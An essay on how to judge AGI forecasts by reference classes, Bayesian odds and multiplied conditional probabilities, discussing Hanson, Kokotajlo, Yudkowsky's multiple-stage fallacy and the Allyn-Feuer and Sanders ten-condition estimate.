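The economist Robin Hanson also relied on past cases but reached almost the opposite conclusion to taw. He looked for sudden jumps in the growth of humanity's total output and, according to Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, found at least two: the growth rate rose about 250-fold with farming and about 60-fold with industry. The industrial economy has now doubled roughly as many times as the farming economy did, so if the pattern holds, another jump may come this century. Hanson projected that the world economy would then double every one to two weeks.

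Hanson's projection is as startling as anything an AI company has forecast, and it comes from an outside view. Its weakness is that it rests on only two earlier jumps, farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought these were too different from each other and from AI to rely on the pattern so heavily, and he saw no reason to stop gathering arguments once Hanson had made the projection. Hanson answered that he had made many other arguments, and that the inside and outside views are two ends of a continuum. Outside views tend to use surface features that have proved useful before, while inside views tend to use ideas about the internal workings of the case. He thought the important question was how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are.

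Extending a trend is another way to rely on the past. In the discussion of *The Weak Inside View*, a commenter defends this approach by citing Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. The commenter argues that people who planned for faster or slower progress failed, while those who just looked at the graph succeeded. A sceptic who prefers track records to arguments therefore has to explain why AI's trend lines do not count as a track record. The sceptic can reply that nuclear capacity also followed a steep trend until 1975. Both sides are then arguing about which trends last, and they need the details to settle that.

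### What people mean by "outside view"

Some of the confusion comes from the term "outside view", which people use for many different things. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo lists the uses he has heard, including counting past cases, extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to a crowd and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. His list for "inside view" is just as mixed, and one well-known model of AI timelines appears on both lists. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class.

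Kokotajlo complains that the other habits get undeserved credibility from the experiments. Psychologists showed that people predict better when they consult their own past results, but not that a claim is probably false because it sounds strange. He also quotes someone who said that because nobody has seen an AGI takeoff, any attempt to understand one must use the outside view. He thinks this is backwards, because the outside view would help much more if we had past takeoffs to consult.

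A reviewer of Kokotajlo's essay objected to its proposed ban on the term "outside view", since people also misuse words such as "truth" and "entropy" and nobody proposes to abandon those. The reviewer had found the outside view very useful, and suggested asking people what they mean by it instead. Kokotajlo called this advice very sensible but stood by his ban. Another reader defended the distinction between arguments based on patterns in past events and arguments based on the mechanisms that cause events. Yudkowsky doubted that a ban would work, because people would just relabel their analogies as "reference class forecasting".

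The milder advice is enough here. When a sceptic says that AGI is unlikely "on the outside view", we can ask which cases are in the reference class and how many of them succeeded.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers have long known that choosing a reference class is a problem. John Venn discussed it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866), and Hans Reichenbach gave the standard definition in 1949, writing that "an individual thing or event may be incorporated in many reference classes" (quoted in *On the Reference Class Problem*, 2014). Each of those classes can give a different probability for the same event.

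Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons will live to 80. Sixty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners have different survival rates, and although all three rates may be accurate, they cannot all be her chance.

Reichenbach proposed using the most specific class for which we have good figures, and many philosophers have followed him. But this rule can't settle a case that belongs to two overlapping classes when we only have figures for each class separately. If an insurer has figures for smokers and for marathon runners but none for smokers who run marathons, the usual view is that it can conclude nothing about someone who does both. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* argues that we can often still draw a reasonable conclusion.

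AGI forecasts belong to two groups with different track records. They are forecasts about software, which since 2022 has tended to reach milestones earlier than forecast when a computer could check the results. They are also predictions that human-level AI will arrive by a given date, and every such prediction that came due by 2012 failed. Hardly any recent predictions of this second kind have come due, so nobody has a useful count of them.

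Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem remains even if, like subjectivists, we treat a probability as a personal degree of belief rather than a frequency. A person who wants sensible beliefs still has to decide which statistics to base them on. Hájek also finds versions of the problem in the classical, logical and propensity theories of probability.

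We have no neutral formula for choosing a reference class, but some choices are better than others. A class is useful when the features we can see correlate with the hidden ones that decide the outcome. Smokers are a good class for predicting illness because smoking damages the body. "Beliefs in a new world" groups forecasts by how exciting they are. Excitement has no effect on whether a machine works, though it may make forecasters careless, which is a reason to discount their confidence a little.

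### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how a base rate and the evidence about a particular case fit together. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely we would be to see the evidence if the forecast were true than if it were false.

Suppose 10% of the forecasts in a class came true, so a new forecast in that class starts with odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is ten times as likely for a true forecast as for a false one raises the odds to 10 to 9, or a probability of 53%. Evidence that is equally common among true and false forecasts leaves the probability at 10%. If the forecast really belongs in a class where 40% came true, it starts with odds of 2 to 3, and evidence ten times as likely for a true forecast raises them to 20 to 3, or 87%.

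| Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0% |
| 1% | 10 | 9% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 10% | 10 | 53% |
| 40% | 1 | 40% |
| 40% | 10 | 87% |

The first row shows the problem with taking taw's 0% literally. No evidence could change a probability of 0%, so someone who held it would still doubt AGI after it had arrived.

In the other rows, a sceptic and a believer can both reason correctly and end up at 10% and 87%. They disagree about which class the forecast belongs to and whether the impressive evidence also appeared before failures, and they can investigate both questions.

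The older technologies show that impressive milestones can be weak evidence for a forecast. Fusion researchers passed many milestones, nuclear reactors worked and astronauts walked on the Moon before the forecasts failed. If impressive milestones come before 80% of successes and 60% of failures, the likelihood ratio is only 1.33, and seeing them raises the probability of success from a base rate of 10% to just 13%. But the ratio depends on the claim. The first Moon landing was excellent evidence that people could land there again, though it barely bore on whether anyone would pay to live there.

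For AI, much of the dispute is about whether high test scores are followed by useful work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean test problems and messy real ones among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure this gap are still rather odd, and include simulated vending machines, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Nobody yet knows the likelihood ratio of test scores for claims about jobs, but it would be high if systems that do well on tests usually went on to do well in such places.

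### "This time is different"

A sceptic can reasonably reply that every failed forecaster had reasons why the new case was special. The nuclear planners had real cost calculations, and O'Neill had a business plan. No two technologies are identical, so someone who accepts any difference as grounds for dismissing the comparison will never learn from failed forecasts.

Lists of mechanisms have a related weakness because they include only the ones somebody has thought of. Fusion's first planners did not know how much heat the plasma would lose through turbulence. Even obstacles people foresaw, such as the constraints the IAEA listed in 1975, did little to change the forecast. AI could have no serious problem with rising costs, physical limits, regulation or weak demand and still fail for a reason not on the list.

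A forecaster can lower an estimate to allow for obstacles that nobody has listed. Suppose AI has to clear four known obstacles, with a 90% chance of clearing each one given that it has cleared the previous ones. The chance of clearing all four is 66%. If unlisted obstacles stopped 30% of comparable projects in the past, the estimate falls to 46%. The 30% has to come from past cases, so forecasters still need the outside view after studying the details.

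This rejoinder supports discounting AI forecasts but not dismissing them. Progress can also come sooner than forecast, as it did in November 2026, when a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis decades before forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof. And sometimes "this time is different" is correct, as it was for reusable rockets after the Space Shuttle. Anyone who says this about AI should be able to name a difference that the failed forecasters could not honestly have claimed. Having customers is one example, since a fusion company in 1980 could promise customers but had none.

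### Ten conditions for AGI by 2043

The most careful recent sceptical forecast does not rely on how similar forecasts turned out. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Allyn-Feuer and Sanders named ten conditions, estimated the chance of each given that the earlier ones held, and multiplied these probabilities to get 0.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were forecasting AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. An AI that was smarter than people but expensive would not count, nor would a cheap one that could do only some jobs. It is therefore a mistake to quote their 0.4% as the chance of AGI. Both describe themselves as very bullish about AI progress. Sanders, who works at OpenAI, considers AGI itself much more likely than this "transformative" kind, for which he has guessed 3% by 2053 and 41% by 2100.

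| Condition | Odds given in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent algorithms for AGI | 60% | Disputed, but much closer |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | Yes for code and proofs, unproven for physical work |
| Running it costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | Costs are falling fast |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Behind |
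| Production of chips and power expands enormously | 46% | Growing fast |
| Regulation does not cause too long a delay | 70% | Delays of months to some data centres |
| AI itself does not cause too long a delay | 90% | Break-ins in 2026 hardly slowed development |
| War does not cause too long a delay | 70% | Chip capacity has kept growing |
| A pandemic does not cause too long a delay | 90% | No such delay so far |
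| A depression does not cause too long a delay | 95% | Investors are still paying |

The cost condition had the lowest odds, and it has changed the most. It required the cost of computation to fall at least 100,000-fold. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a fixed test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. At that pace, a 100,000-fold fall would take five to seven years. At 3.5-fold a year, the slowest of the recent price estimates, it would take about nine. Starting from 2023, even the slowest rate would reach 100,000-fold by about 2032.

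The comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI, because those price falls apply to abilities that models already have, while the price of the best performance has been rising. Still, 16% now looks too low, at least for office work.

The estimate was low partly because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from how much computation the brain does. Paul Christiano read their paper as saying that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second. An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵, so matching one brain would take between 100,000 and a million of them. The 15 million the world had in January 2026 would then have matched between 15 and 150 people. AI was already writing most of the code at one leading laboratory that autumn, which is hard to reconcile with such a small workforce. However, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did allow for algorithms far more efficient than the brain, and they denied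 that a computer would have to simulate neurons precisely.

Robots are now the strongest part of their case. Sanders pointed out that plenty of people would happily operate robots remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly anyone employs them to do it. A human operator supplies all the intelligence such a robot needs, so the obstacle must be the hardware. Learning in the physical world is also slow. Sanders attributes this to the cycle of deploying a system, collecting data, retraining it and deploying it again, only part of which faster chips can speed up. Since 2023, robots and driverless cars have fallen behind forecasts, while software has moved ahead of them.

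We have learned little so far about whether the five conditions about delay will hold, because most of the period in which a war or a strict law could intervene is still to come. Together, the conditions had a 38% chance of holding. If the risk were spread evenly from mid-2023 to the end of 2043, getting through the first three and a half years would raise that chance to only about 45%, and the chance for regulation alone from 70% to 74%.

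### The risk in multiplying

AI forecasters tend to distrust arguments that rely on long chains of conditions. Yudkowsky's main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

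Yudkowsky describes three mistakes people make when they multiply the probabilities of a series of conditions. They forget that each probability should assume success at every earlier stage. A candidate who has passed four stages, for example, is probably stronger than anyone thought. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so a long enough list of conditions will make anything look improbable. Ten conditions at 80% each give a combined probability of 11%, while ten at 95% give 60%, and few people could say with confidence whether 80% or 95% is right for any one condition.

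The name is unfortunate, because multiplying conditional probabilities is valid mathematics. Readers of the essay objected that calling the method a fallacy lets people reject an estimate without finding a mistake in it, and one recalled that the top forecasters in a large tournament used the method all the time. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the opposite mistake, in which people seem to neglect to multiply the probabilities of a chain of independent events when they should. Someone with a 90% chance of opening each of ten locks has only a 35% chance of opening them all, which is lower than most people would guess.

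In the forum discussion of their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that AI progress, running costs and chip production are "massively correlated". They said they had allowed for this, and that their estimate for chips would have been much lower than 46% if they had not assumed that the earlier conditions were met.

That defence doesn't answer Christiano's objection. He argued in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* that the conditions are not all necessary, because success in one can make up for failure in another. An algorithm that is ten times as efficient needs a tenth of the chips. A very capable AI can manage with clumsy robots, and a moderately capable one could still be useful in robots that cost millions of dollars each. He compared the method to calculating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will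 be above its average by assuming that each of the five must be above its own, which gives 1 in 32 when the correct answer is 1 in 2.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied again that their probabilities were conditional. That addresses correlation but not substitution, so Christiano has the stronger argument here. He and Sanders agreed that they disagreed most about how fast AI would improve itself. If AI can do research, it could help with the algorithms, chips and robots at the same time, and early success would leave less time for a war or a new law to interfere. METR's findings at Anthropic in 2026 are some evidence for Christiano's view, although outsiders still dispute how much of the acceleration AI caused.

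The result also depends heavily on the inputs. Raising the probability of the cost condition from 16% to 80% increases the result from 0.4% to only 2%. Raising all of the first five conditions to 80% gives 12%, and also setting the other five to 95% each gives 25%, more than 60 times the original result. None of these inputs would seem outlandish for a single condition. A reader can reasonably use the list as a good guide to what has to go right, and put very little weight on the 0.4%.

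Believers can misuse arithmetic too. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing alternative routes can inflate a probability, just as listing stages can shrink it. If ten routes to AGI each had a 10% chance and were independent, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all ten depend on the same supply of chips, they may fail together, and the true figure could be much closer to 10%.

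### Tests for a sound dismissal

These arguments suggest six tests for anyone who wants to reject a forecast because similar ones failed:

1. The sceptic can list the members of the class, successes included, and chose them without regard to how they turned out.
2. The old forecasts and the new one make the same kind of claim, about capability, cost, adoption or a date.
3. The new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other.
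4. Whatever broke the old forecasts could also break the new one, and the old forecasters got the money or other inputs that their forecasts assumed.
5. The evidence for the new forecast was about as common before the failures as before the successes.
6. The sceptic ends with a probability above zero and can say what would raise it.

Some dismissals are sound. Suppose a car company's chief executive announces that its cars will drive themselves everywhere within three years. Brooks's list has 18 such forecasts from executives that had come due by the start of 2026, and none had come true. The new forecast makes the same kind of claim about the same technology, and the obstacles remain, such as rare situations on the road and the need for approval city by city. Under Laplace's rule, it has a 5% chance of coming true. That estimate is probably a little low, because the 18 executives were reading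 the same news and copying one another. If their forecasts amount to only three independent cases, the chance is 20%. Both figures are low enough to justify doubting the date without studying the company's software.

Taw's dismissal of superhuman AI fails most of the tests. It had no list, it mixed prophecies with engineering, and its conclusion was zero.

A sceptic of AGI can make a much stronger case from AI's own failed forecasts than from failed prophecies or forecasts about nuclear power, fusion and space settlement. Of the 95 dated predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, 15 had come due and failed by 2012. Those 15 also predicted AGI, and applying Laplace's rule of succession to them gives a starting estimate of 6% that a new predicted date will be right. The sample is somewhat unfair, because only predictions with the earliest dates could have failed by then.

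It is also weakest on the fifth test. Forecasters in 1970 had nothing like a system that could complete two-fifths of a set of paid freelance projects. If such evidence is ten times likelier when the forecast is true, it raises the forecast's probability from 6% to 38%. If it is only twice as likely, as a sceptic might think, the probability rises to 11%. People can reasonably disagree about how strong this evidence is, and a sceptic has good reason to doubt a particular date, but not enough to ignore the forecast.

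### "Experts always underestimate technology"

Believers in AI also dismiss doubts because similar ones proved wrong. When an expert doubts that AI will do something, they recall the experts who doubted aeroplanes or solar power and stop listening.

As a general rule, this fails the first test because the list leaves out everyone who expected too much. Experts have often been wrong, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give cases of both underestimates and overestimates. The overestimates include the missed dates for self-driving cars and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists.

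A narrower version of this argument is sounder. When the AI researchers surveyed in 2022 were wrong about a milestone, they had expected it too late. If an expert now says that AI will need decades to prove some type of theorem, that record is a sound reason for doubt, but not proof, since it comes from one survey and ChatGPT alone accounts for much of it. The record also provides little evidence about robots or how quickly hospitals will buy a new system, because those forecasts can fail for reasons unrelated to proving theorems.

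The fifth test catches the easily missed mistake of treating expert doubt as a good sign because experts have been wrong before. Experts doubted some technologies that later worked, but they also doubted many that never did, such as perpetual motion machines. Stories about experts who were wrong cannot show how often doubt was justified. Suppose experts doubted half of the technologies that eventually succeeded and 90% of those that failed. If a technology had a 40% chance of success to begin with, expert doubt would then lower the estimate to 27%.
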